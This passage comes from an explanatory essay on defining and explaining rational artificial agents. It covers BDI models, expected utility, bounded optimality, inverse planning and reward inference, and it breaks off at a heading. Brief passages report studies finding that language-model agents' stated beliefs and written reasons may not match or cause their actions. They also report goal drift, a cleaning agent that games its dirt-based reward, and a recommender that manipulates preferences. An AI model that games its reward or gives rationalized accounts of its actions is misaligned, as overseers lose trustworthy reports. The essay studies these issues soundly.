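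Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, tested whether different actions call for different types of explanation. Thirty people rated the usefulness and naturalness of explanations that three algorithms gave for an agent's actions, and the ratings supported the idea. The delivery robot shows why this might be so. "To deliver the parcel" is a true explanation of why it turned round, but it would not help the puzzled worker, who needs to know that the road is closed. If the robot rings a doorbell, its goal is a helpful explanation, while its belief that there is a doorbell explains very little.

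These studies had samples of 20 and 30, so they are stronger evidence that the choice of explanation matters than of which type to choose. They measured people's opinions of explanations rather than whether explanations improve joint work. In tests with mixed teams of people and agents, explanations improved the human members' experience but did not always improve the team's performance.

The log also doesn't record everything that shaped an action. An aircraft in OASIS could sometimes arrive on time by flying low at full speed, but its agent had no plan for this because programmers gave it only the plans that use the least fuel. A controller who asked why the aircraft wasn't flying low would not find the answer in the agent's beliefs and goals. Likewise, the delivery robot's log would leave out the tram-track ban if a programmer had put it in the steering software rather than in the plans.

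### Kibble's objection

In *Communication Breakdown?*, Kibble argues that BDI models fall short of a full account of rationality. He starts from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's view that such an account has to guide action, explain and predict it, and assess it against some norm. BDI agents can choose suitable means to their ends. But Kibble, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, thinks a rational agent must also be able to defend what it says and does when others challenge it, and to challenge them in turn. It should be able to respond to doubts about whether its claims are true, sincere, or appropriate in the circumstances.

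Kibble finds the gap clearest when BDI agents communicate. Suppose the delivery robot tells another robot that the long route is closed. In the standard language for such messages, developed by the organisation FIPA, the intended effect is that the second robot comes to believe this. It doesn't have to, and whether it does depends on how much it trusts the first robot. FIPA also advises developers to rely on fixed sequences of messages, because working from the meanings of the messages alone would be "an extremely ambitious undertaking". If the second robot has just driven along the long route and found it open, it can disregard the message, but Kibble finds no mechanism in these systems for challenging a claim on specific grounds or answering with evidence.

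He also suggests that the BDI picture of the mind is too tidy. In these models, beliefs and desires constrain intentions, but a person's intentions can also influence their beliefs and desires. For example, a politician who wants to overthrow a tyrant may be more willing to believe reports that the tyrant has terrible weapons.

A defender can accept most of this. Rao and Georgeff claimed only "the necessity (though not the adequacy)" of beliefs, desires and intentions, and only for systems that have to act in real time. How much the omissions matter also depends on what a complete account would include, and AI researchers have not agreed on that. A system that sequences aircraft may not need to be able to argue, and it is arguably better if its desires do not shape its beliefs.

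This defence is weaker where people rely on the agent's explanations. The depot worker may reply that she has just walked the long route and found it open. The robot can tell her which belief made it turn, but unless someone has written a plan for such conversations, it can neither justify that belief to her nor consider her evidence against it.

### Adding a language model

Much recent work tries to combine the fluency of language models with the older belief-desire-intention structure. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a design in which the model may propose beliefs and draft plans, while the surrounding program adopts, monitors and revises them by explicit rules. A candidate goal becomes an intention only after passing a filter, such as a feasibility check or a person's approval. The program then carries out the plan step by step unless new evidence, a failed condition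 or excessive risk triggers a review. This is close to Rao and Georgeff's loop, except that a language model supplies some of the inputs.

*Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes a simulated child used to train volunteers for a children's helpline. A rule-based BDI system controls the structure of the child's conversation, and a language model helps make it realistic. The paper advises against letting the model replace the BDI system, because language models are not explicitly trained to turn what they read into structured mental states. NatBDI, a system covered in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), goes further and stores its beliefs and plans in ordinary language. A separate model checks whether the agent's beliefs imply that a plan's conditions are met.

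Other designs keep the terms "belief", "desire" and "intention" but let a language model make the decision. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) simulates people deciding, for example, whether to adopt a new technology. A language model receives each simulated person's beliefs, desires and intentions, along with social details and memories, and produces the action. In a classical BDI agent, the program uses beliefs to choose a plan, so they affect the choice by design. Here the model may give a belief great weight or ignore it, and labelling an input a belief doesn't determine which.

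Several experiments suggest that agents' stated beliefs are only loosely linked to their actions. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) had language models play characters in the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another. The models' stated beliefs did not consistently match how their characters played, and telling the models about the task when asking for their beliefs did not improve the match. The models were Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which are now old. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that the plans and reasons such agents write out may be post-hoc rationalizations.

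*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines the link between belief and action in a simulated grid. Models sometimes acted badly even though the information they needed was still available inside them. When a model revised its choice of action, a change in whether its explicit beliefs were correct explained the revision in only a small fraction of cases. But editing the text of a model's reasoning strongly changed which action it preferred, so the written reasoning did influence what the models did.

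There is also evidence that a model's internal beliefs can affect its choices. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers strengthened a model's internal representation of a belief it had not selected, then measured whether its final choice shifted toward that belief. The paper reports that a belief's dominance causally drives the choice. The "action" in this test was answering a question, which is a much shorter step from belief to behaviour than making a delivery across town.

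Language agents also face the problem of commitment on long tasks. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) connects the BDI tradition with studies of two failures in these agents. In goal drift, an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given. In premature commitment, it settles early on a course that may be wrong. The bold and cautious agents in Tileworld similarly had to choose whether to persist or reconsider, but their designers could set how often they reconsidered.

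If the surrounding program makes the decision, the stated belief at least helps to cause the action, but the language model can still get the belief wrong. Suppose the message at 9:04 says that the long route is closed to lorries, and the model records it as closed to everyone. The robot turns round, and its log correctly records that it did so because it believed the road was closed. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that the explicit record also keep the evidence for each interpretation, its uncertainty and its history. An engineer could then find the original message next to the belief and see that the robot had no need to turn back.

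## What counts as rational for an artificial agent

The robot that misread the message about lorries had a good reason to turn round, judging by its log. In the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) judge an action by how well an agent could expect it to turn out, given what the agent had perceived. Under this definition the robot still made a mistake, because the message it had received closed the road only to lorries, so it could have expected to do better by driving on.

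Their definition doesn't require foresight. In their example, a man sees an old friend across an empty street and starts to cross, and a cargo door falls from a passing airliner and kills him. He acted rationally, because nothing he had seen gave him reason to expect the door. A person with radar that could detect the door would have been more successful, but that wouldn't have made them more rational than he was.

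Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University give the book's definition in full. For each possible sequence of percepts, or inputs from its sensors, a rational agent selects the action with the highest expected score on some performance measure, given the evidence in that sequence and any knowledge its designers built in. In symbols, the agent is a function f: P* → A, where P* is the set of percept sequences and A is the set of actions. The designer writes a program to compute the actions because a table of the whole function, though possible in principle, would be too long. If the delivery robot takes one of ten possible readings each minute, the table for a 16-minute trip has more than ten million billion rows.

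Whether an agent counts as rational depends heavily on the performance measure. Russell and Norvig imagine a cleaning agent that scores points for the dirt it picks up. A clever one would bring in dirt each morning and clean it up, so its designer should reward clean floors instead. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), place the measure outside the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. Anyone who calls the delivery robot rational therefore has to specify whose performance measure they are using.

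### Expected utility and its axioms

An agent rarely knows exactly what an action will lead to, so it needs a way to score actions with uncertain results. The usual score is expected utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the formula for an action a is essentially this:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of o, a number that measures how good o is. If the delivery robot loses one unit of utility per minute, the formula reproduces the earlier comparison of expected times. With a 0.5 chance of a blockage, the short route scores −20 and the long one −16.

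A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to determine which choice is rational. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by a short route, which is equally likely to take 10 or 30 minutes, or by a long route, which always takes 16. If arriving in 10 minutes is worth 10, in 16 minutes 8, and in 30 minutes nothing, the short route has an expected value of 5 and the long one 8. If the parcel is a hot meal and arriving in 16 minutes is worth only 3, the ranking is the same, but the short route is now better, with 5 against 3. An observer who knows only that the robot prefers to be early can't tell which route is rational.

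One argument for maximising expected utility is that it gives better results in the long run. Over enough independent mornings, the short route will almost certainly average close to 20 minutes, so the long one will save about four minutes a trip. But the mornings aren't independent if a burst pipe blocks the road all week, and some decisions come up only once.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that doesn't rely on repetition. They considered an agent's preferences between gambles, where a gamble gives each of several outcomes some probability. The theorem has four axioms, which the AI researcher Abram Demski summarises roughly as follows:

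1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
4. Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that includes A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

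The robot's routes illustrate continuity. It prefers 10 minutes to 16 and 16 to 30, and it is indifferent between a certain 16 minutes and a gamble with a 0.3 chance of 30 minutes and a 0.7 chance of 10. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. The preferences determine that function except for its zero point and its unit, which can vary much as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

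### Money pumps

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump. A scheduling agent might prefer a morning slot to a noon slot, noon to evening, and evening to morning, and be willing to pay a penny for each swap to a slot it prefers. If it starts with the morning slot, it will pay to switch to evening, then to noon, then back to morning. It will have spent three pence to end up where it began, and a trader could repeat the cycle until the agent ran out of money.

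Philosophers have devised similar traps for agents that violate the other axioms. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, argues for transitivity and independence on the grounds that agents that violate them lose out. A reader commented that the theorem needs all four axioms, so defending two does not show that a sensible agent must have a utility function.

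Completeness, which requires an agent to have a judgment about every pair of options, is the hardest rule to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality constrains only the judgments an agent actually makes. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the agent could fill in the gaps without breaking the other rules.

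An agent with gaps in its preferences can look easy to exploit. Suppose a courier robot has no preference between a fast job and a careful one, even when the fast job pays an extra 50p. It might swap the fast job with the extra 50p for the careful job, then swap the careful job for the fast one at the ordinary fee, leaving it 50p worse off. The robot can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing any job that is worse than one of those. This rule protects its money but makes it harder to understand. An observer who sees it turn down the fast job at the ordinary fee will wrongly conclude that it prefers careful jobs.

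Transitivity is also open to dispute. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a machine that gives electric shocks, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000 and can only be turned up. He gets $10,000 for each step, and each step increases the pain by too little to notice. It seems reasonable for him to prefer every setting to the one before it, and to prefer setting 0 over setting 1,000, where he would have $10 million and be in agony. His preferences form a cycle, but it is hard to say which of them is mistaken.

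In practice, an agent may never meet the trader, who would have to know its preferences and offer it the right swaps in the right order. If that is unlikely and the loss would be small, a designer could reasonably spend her time on something else. A defender of the argument can answer that the trader only exposes an existing fault, since the scheduling agent's own preferences lead it to pay and gain nothing. This answer is convincing for cycles like the one between delivery slots, but less so for the courier robot, which loses nothing as long as it follows its rule.

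The theorem shows that someone can describe an agent that obeys the axioms as maximising expected utility, but not that the agent has a utility function inside it. The argument for expected utility needs a further premise, that an agent who fits this description really has the probabilities and utilities it assigns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this premise the Reality Condition. Critics reply that the same preferences also fit a description in which the agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability and it doesn't maximise expected utility. We need other evidence to choose between the two descriptions, especially since any finite record of behaviour maximises some utility function.

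### Why perfect rationality is out of reach

Russell and Subramanian call an agent perfectly rational if it maximises expected utility at every instant, given what it has perceived so far. Such an agent can be wrong about the world, but it must choose the best action without delay. Since computing which action to take requires time, they conclude that no perfectly rational agent exists in any non-trivial environment.

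A chess program could search every line of play to the end of the game and pick the best move, but it would lose on time long before it finished. Russell and Subramanian would call this program calculatively rational, because it eventually returns what would have been the rational choice when it began searching. They say it may take 10^50 times too long. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, adds that machines can't maximise utility even on a chessboard, which is a tiny, fully visible part of the world with known rules.

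A machine may therefore be able to compute the right action in principle, but not in time. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of someone deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car. The decision is not very useful if it takes more than a few seconds. The delivery robot with 20 addresses had the same problem with its slower planner.

Russell and Subramanian argue that AI researchers were aiming for calculative rationality. They designed programs that were right in principle, then used approximations and faster methods to get as close as they could to perfect rationality. Russell and Subramanian suspect, but can't prove, that a program designed this way might be a poor starting point for one that has to work within real limits.

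### Satisficing and the cost of thinking

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the American economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon introduced that term in the 1950s as part of his case against the perfectly rational "economic man". He wanted a theory of rational choice that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have in the environments where they live.

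His best-known proposal is satisficing, in which the agent sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. Suppose the delivery robot will accept any route under 20 minutes, and its planner would find routes of 24, 18 and 14 minutes in that order. The robot takes the 18-minute route and never finds the 14-minute one. Stopping there saves search time, though someone with a map might call the choice a mistake.

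How high the aspiration level should be is a separate question. Russell and Subramanian say that people have worked out the best level for certain problems, but only while keeping the rest of the agent's design fixed. They say satisficing describes how some real agents behave but does not provide a general method for building good ones.

In 1971, the British mathematician I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which is ordinary maximising of expected utility, from type II rationality, which also takes into account the time and effort spent deliberating. Under type II rationality, an agent should think about a decision only as long as doing so is worth the time.

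Suppose the delivery robot is partway along the long route and could stop for two minutes to replan. Replanning has a 0.1 chance of finding a way to save six minutes. On average it would save 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 minutes and take 2, so the value of the computation is −1.4 minutes. The robot should drive on, even though a passer-by who knows a shortcut will think it careless. Replanning would be worthwhile if its chance of success were better than one in three, or if it took less than 36 seconds.

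More thinking is also worthless if it can't change the decision. If the robot knows that the probability of a blockage on the short route is between 0.4 and 0.6, it gains nothing by working out the exact figure before it leaves the depot, because the long route is better at any value above 0.3. Russell applied this idea to chess. Good players don't spend time on how they would win if their opponent made a stupid reply, because the opponent probably won't make one. He found that a program could get very good results by controlling its search in a similar way, choosing the computations it expected to improve its final decision fastest.

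Russell and Subramanian call an agent metalevel rational if it finds the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. This is their interpretation of Good's type II rationality, and it leads to a regress. The robot had to estimate the figure of 0.1, which takes time, and so does deciding how long to spend on the estimate. Russell and Subramanian point out that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem. Simple rules, such as a limit on how far ahead a chess program looks, help in practice, but nobody has reason to suppose they are the best possible.

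### Choosing a program instead of an action

A designer can escape the regress by doing the optimising herself before the agent starts work. Russell argues that it makes no sense to ask which action is rational for a limited machine, because the question amounts to asking what the machine should do when it can't calculate what it should do. She can ask instead which program would do best on average. A machine is bounded-optimal if it runs that program:

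l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over every program l that can run on M

M is the machine, and E is the set of environments it may face, each with a probability. V is the average utility that results when M runs the program l in those environments. Perfect rationality uses the same measure of success but takes the maximum over every possible function from percepts to actions, including those that no program on M could carry out in time.

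At least one program always meets this standard, because a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Far fewer of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results in tournaments, though Russell and Subramanian didn't claim to know which.

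They did find optimal programs for a simpler problem. An automatic mail sorter has to read each letter's address and send the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives, or the machine jams. Suppose it has several methods for reading addresses, some slower and more accurate than others. If the next letter arrives at a known time, the best program uses the most accurate method that finishes before then. If the value of sorting a letter instead falls by a fixed amount each second, the best program uses the method whose accuracy is worth most after subtracting the value lost while it runs.

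The delivery robot likewise spends a fixed amount of time on replanning. Suppose it can also run a 15-second check with a 0.07 chance of finding the six-minute saving. The check saves 0.42 minutes on average and takes 0.25, for a net gain of 0.17 minutes. Driving straight on gains nothing, and the two-minute replan loses 1.4 minutes on average. A program that does the quick check and then moves on is the best of the three.

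When the deadline is uncertain, a program may do well to run a poor method before a better one. In an example from Russell and Subramanian, three methods take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Starting with the best method is worth only 0.21 on average, because there is a 70% chance that the deadline comes before it finishes. Running the 2-second method and then the 5-second one is worth 0.25. An observer who sees only the letters read by the 2-second method may not understand why anyone would build a program that reads so poorly.

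Limits can also change which strategies are rational in a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, they defect in every round. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. But Abraham Neyman proved that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines with limited memory. Russell and Subramanian count this as a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

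Finding the best program for a robot in a real city is far beyond these methods. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein considers bounded optimality difficult to achieve in practice and finds reasoning about what to compute more promising. Russell and Subramanian suggest a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on hard enough problems as any program on the original machine. Computer scientists compare algorithms in a similar way, by how their performance changes as problems grow.

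### When good design looks careless

Suppose the delivery robot receives 100 traffic alerts in a year, and can respond to each by replanning for two minutes or ignoring it. On ten occasions, replanning would save six minutes, for a net gain of four. On the other 90, it would waste two. Over the year, replanning every time would gain 40 minutes and lose 180, so the better program ignores the alerts. A customer who sees the robot ignore one of the ten useful alerts will think it is faulty. She is right that replanning would have saved time on that occasion, but a program that replanned after every alert would lose her more time over the year.

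If the robot had a chip that could replan in 20 seconds, ignoring alerts would be a design fault, because replanning at every alert would take about 33 minutes a year and save 60. Whether the robot should ignore alerts therefore depends on how fast it can replan, but a slow robot and a fast one look the same to people on the pavement.

An observer could predict a perfectly rational agent from its goals and evidence alone, as Newell hoped to do at the knowledge level. To predict a bounded-optimal agent, she may also need to know how fast it computes, how much it can remember and which situations its designers expected it to face. The more closely the designers fit the program to these conditions, the more its behaviour can puzzle someone who doesn't know them. A BDI agent's log might not explain why the agent didn't replan, because its designers made that decision months earlier.

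Even someone who can read the best program may find it hard to make sense of. Dennett reached a similar conclusion about human institutions when he considered how a philosophy department should choose PhD students. Russell and Subramanian agree with him that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating". A designer who wants people to understand her robot may therefore have to give up some performance, unless the performance measure already rewards being understood.

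Allowing for limits makes it easier to excuse real mistakes. Russell says that many researchers now reinterpret apparent human irrationality as the result of a good program running on limited hardware, and that this works if they make enough assumptions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for instance, suggests that people estimate probabilities by drawing samples instead of calculating them, which may explain some of their systematic errors. An observer could likewise explain any bad turn by the delivery robot by supposing that its processor is slow, so she needs separate evidence of the limit. She might time the robot's replies and check whether it makes worse choices when it has less time to plan.

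### Objections to expected utility

Bounded optimality changes what the designer optimises, but it still needs a utility function and probabilities, so the objections to expected utility also apply to it. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility, describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends and lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't be measured against each other, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

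Imprecise probabilities are a problem for the delivery robot in a new city. With no data on roadworks, it may only be able to estimate that the chance of a blockage on the short route is between 0.2 and 0.6. The short route is better if that chance is below 0.3; otherwise the long one is. The formula doesn't determine which route to take unless someone picks a number that the evidence doesn't support.

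In a famous example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them would also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. The second pair of options differs from the first only in that an 89% chance of nothing replaces an 89% chance of $1 million in both options, and independence requires that this make no difference. People who stand by both choices can say that certainty is worth something in itself.

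In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply the case against expected utility to AI. They say that alignment researchers have traditionally expected sufficiently advanced systems to maximise expected utility, even though people often don't. They argue that an agent can be rational without doing so, because rationality doesn't require one consistent set of preferences over everything. In their view, analysing AI systems as utility maximisers is therefore little help in predicting how the systems will behave, and it takes experiments to find out how consistent the choices of actual language models are.

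They also argue that maximising expected utility is not sufficient for rationality, because the theory has no standard for which preferences are acceptable. A robot that preferred blocking more wheelchair ramps to blocking fewer could satisfy all four axioms. They recommend building tools whose preferences are consistent only within their own task, or systems that reason about what they ought to prefer. A route planner of the first kind would rank today's routes consistently but would not rank possible futures for the city.

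Critics who favour a relational view object to treating rationality as something an agent has on its own. Dignum (2022), in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, argues that letting algorithms make decisions without human intervention and insight has led to bias and exclusion. She says that what is right depends on the situation, and that responsibility belongs to the people who build and use a system. Some cognitive scientists make a related point about humans, suggesting in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that rationality may be primarily social, since science, law and markets look more like the work of many people correcting one another than of one mind.

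A defender of expected utility can accept much of this. The theory doesn't require selfish preferences, so a designer can make the utility function account for exclusion, noise, blocked ramps and anything else people care about. The theory also isn't meant to determine which preferences are good. If the delivery robot's measure ignores wheelchair users, the designers chose a bad measure, and abandoning expected utility would not make them choose a better one. Without some such standard, it is also hard to prove that one program is better than another, as Russell and Subramanian did for the mail sorter.

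That answers Dignum better than it answers Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. To put blocked ramps into a utility function, someone has to decide how many minutes of delivery time one blocked ramp is worth. If there is no right exchange rate, that person has made the number up, and the robot will act on it every day. The defender can reply that the robot has to choose a route, so it will make some trade-off whatever its designers think. This is true, but the robot could also treat keeping ramps clear as a rule and compare times only among the routes that obey it. Such a rule fits the view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who would rather have AI systems meet the standards of their role than maximise anyone's preferences.

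Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi surveyed AI research and found no unified definition of a rational agent. They note that some definitions concern how a system reasons and others how it behaves, and that some take people as the model while others take an ideal. Even Russell's list varies, with the survey including Simon's bounded rationality where Russell and Subramanian have metalevel rationality. Leslie Kaelbling and Brian Hedden, who began teaching a course on AI and rationality at MIT in 2025, present the definition to their students as disputed.

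Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models can look irrational because people judge them by standards that differ from their training goals. For example, a model trained to continue text might give a wrong answer to a logic puzzle because that answer often follows the puzzle in its training data. The answer may be good by the standard used in training, but a person who wanted the puzzle solved can still call it irrational, as long as she says that she is judging it by her own standard.

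## Inferring goals from actions, and why the answer is not unique

To judge a robot by its own standard, we first have to find out what it is trying to do. People usually work out an agent's goal by watching it and assuming it won't waste effort. They infer that a guest who walks straight to the coffee machine probably wants coffee, and that one who walks past it to the window probably doesn't.

Infants seem to make the same assumption. The psychologists György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed infants of 6 to 12 months animations of simple moving shapes. As Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) explain in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, the infants expected a shape to keep taking the most efficient path to its goal, even when its surroundings changed. If a shape has been going round a barrier to reach another shape and the barrier disappears, an infant who assumes efficiency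 will expect the shape to go straight across instead of repeating the detour. Infants who knew any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal could infer the third.

Gergely's group called this way of interpreting movement the teleological stance. It connects an action directly to a goal and the surroundings, so an infant can use it without understanding what a belief is. Liu and Spelke (2016) say that children attribute beliefs and desires by the age of five, but that the origins of this ability are an open question. The teleological stance would not help much with the delivery robot, because an observer who considers only the road and the goal cannot explain a detour caused by a wrong estimate of the traffic.

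### From actions to probable goals

Baker and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation that they call inverse planning. They start with a model of how an agent would plan if it had a certain goal, then use Bayes' rule to work backwards from what it did:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left side is the probability of a goal, given what the agent did and where. It is proportional to the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way multiplied by the prior, which is the probability of the goal before anyone saw the actions.

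Suppose the delivery robot goes straight to the office on 80% of mornings, and on the other 20% it first collects letters from a post room on the long route. An observer sees it set off along the long route. She thinks a robot collecting letters would go that way nine times in ten, and a robot with no letters to collect only one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is collecting letters rises from 0.2 to (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.69.

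The figure of one in ten comes from a rule for imperfect planning. Baker and colleagues assume that agents usually choose the best action, with the probability of each action proportional to e^(β × value). When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very high, it almost always chooses the best action. If the observer puts the chance of a blockage at 0.1, the short route scores −12 and the long one −16. With β at 0.55, a robot going straight to the office would take the long route about 10% of the time.

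If she learns that the robot's own estimate is 0.5, the short route scores −20 and the probability of the detour rises to about 90%. The detour is now equally likely under both goals, so seeing the robot take it leaves the probability of letters at 0.2. Her inference about the robot's goal therefore depends on what she assumes about its beliefs.

### Aliens in a maze

To test whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animations of small circles moving through a grid. The researchers told participants that the circles were intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three places marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the aliens' way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

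In the most revealing animations, an alien went around the wall when it could have gone through the gap. An alien heading for B would have arrived sooner by using the gap, so participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be the goal, even when the alien's latest steps fitted both equally well. When the wall had no gap, the same path was not evidence against B.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien make one or more trips and predicted its path from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared the answers with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule that considers only the alien's latest move. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

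| Assumption about the alien | Goal during the trip | Goal looking back | Path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

These are close matches, but in the first experiment the simple rule does almost as well as the best model. The rule fails mainly on animations like the one with the unused gap. No single version of inverse planning fits best across the experiments. People allowed for changing goals in the first two experiments and for stops in the third, so the formula predicts their answers only when it is given the right list of possible goals. The instructions also told participants that the circles had goals, so the experiments show how people choose among goals but not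 how they decide that something has a goal at all.

The third experiment also shows how people avoid inventing goals. Baker and colleagues note that infinitely many goals fit any behaviour, and that a complicated goal can always fit better than a simple one. If a man wanders a little on his way home, an observer could explain every detour as an errand. Bayes' rule makes such explanations less probable because complicated goals have lower priors. But if he goes well out of his way to pass through the same square from several starting points, an errand there becomes the better explanation. Participants' predictions followed the same pattern.

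### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and a program looks for the policy that earns the most reward. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem of finding the reward function from observed optimal behaviour. A solution could help a machine learn a skill from an expert, or help a scientist find out what an animal is optimising.

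They began by describing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There are always several, and some are useless. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that one is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, just as a constant utility does.

Early methods dealt with this by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outscores the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy would then score the same. But suppose the program can give each route any score from −1 to 1 and has only observed the robot taking the detour. The widest margin comes from scoring the long route 1 and the short one −1. The program would then infer that the robot strongly likes the long route and strongly dislikes the short one, without taking travel time into account.

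Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because the zero point and unit of the reward don't affect which policy is best. An observer can narrow down the possible rewards by watching an optimal agent in many different environments. If a new bridge or a diversion changes the travel times and the robot changes its route to match, its reward probably depends on travel time. This works only if the agent is optimal, or if the observer knows how it falls short.

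### Three explanations for one detour

Suppose the observer knows nothing about the delivery robot except that it took the long route. She can explain the detour in at least three ways:

- **A belief.** The robot wants to save time and puts the chance of a blockage above 0.3.
- **A preference.** It puts that chance at 0.1, but it likes the long route enough to spend an extra eight minutes on it.
- **A planning fault.** It puts the chance at 0.1 and wants only to save time, but its planner treats the short route as blocked every day.

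She can test these explanations by showing the robot that the short route is clear. If the belief about roadworks explained the detour, the robot will now take the short route. If it still goes the long way, she could distinguish the preference from the fault by waiting for a diversion that stretches the long route to 20 minutes. A robot that would spend eight extra minutes to take the long route, but not ten, will switch to the short one. A robot with the faulty planner will still take the long route, because it compares 20 minutes with 30.

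If the robot switches, the observer may conclude that it likes the long route, but a different fault would have the same effect. A robot whose planner wrongly subtracts eight minutes from the long route's time will make the same choices as a robot with that preference on every test she can devise. She still needs to know which one the robot has, because an engineer should repair a fault but might respect a preference.

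Allowing for random mistakes doesn't solve this, because a fault in the planner is not random. Suppose the robot has no letters to collect and takes the long route only because of the tram-track ban. The observer who expected a robot with no letters to go that way one time in ten put the probability of letters at 0.69 after one detour. If she assumes that the robot has the same errand each morning, a second detour raises the figure to about 0.95, and further detours make her still more confident of an errand that doesn't exist.

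### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this problem is general. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help.

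Even then, she can't rule out any reward function. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. The table shows some pairs of planner and reward function that all produce the delivery robot's actual routes.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Looks for the highest expected reward | −1 for each minute of travel |
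| Ignores the reward and produces the robot's actual routes | Always 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else |
| Looks for the lowest expected reward | 1 for each minute of travel |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three pairs in the middle degenerate. The last pair describes a robot that wants to be as late as possible and always picks the worst way of achieving this. This pair looks absurd, but the behaviour it predicts is exactly that of the robot that hurries.

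*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, compares such pairs to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data could tell the theories apart, and a scientist can use either one for prediction. But the difference matters to someone who wants to help the robot, because she should clear the road if the robot wants to be early and block the road if it wants to be late.

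Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how badly a helper can do. A policy's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for a given reward function. For any policy the helper adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible for any policy and any reward function. A helper that can't rule out any reward functions therefore can't rule out regret this large.

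The same ambiguity affects systems that influence the people they are learning from. If a program shows people manipulative advertisements and they buy the products, it may infer that they really like the products. Their behaviour would be explained equally well if their preferences never changed and the advertisements led them to act against those preferences.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

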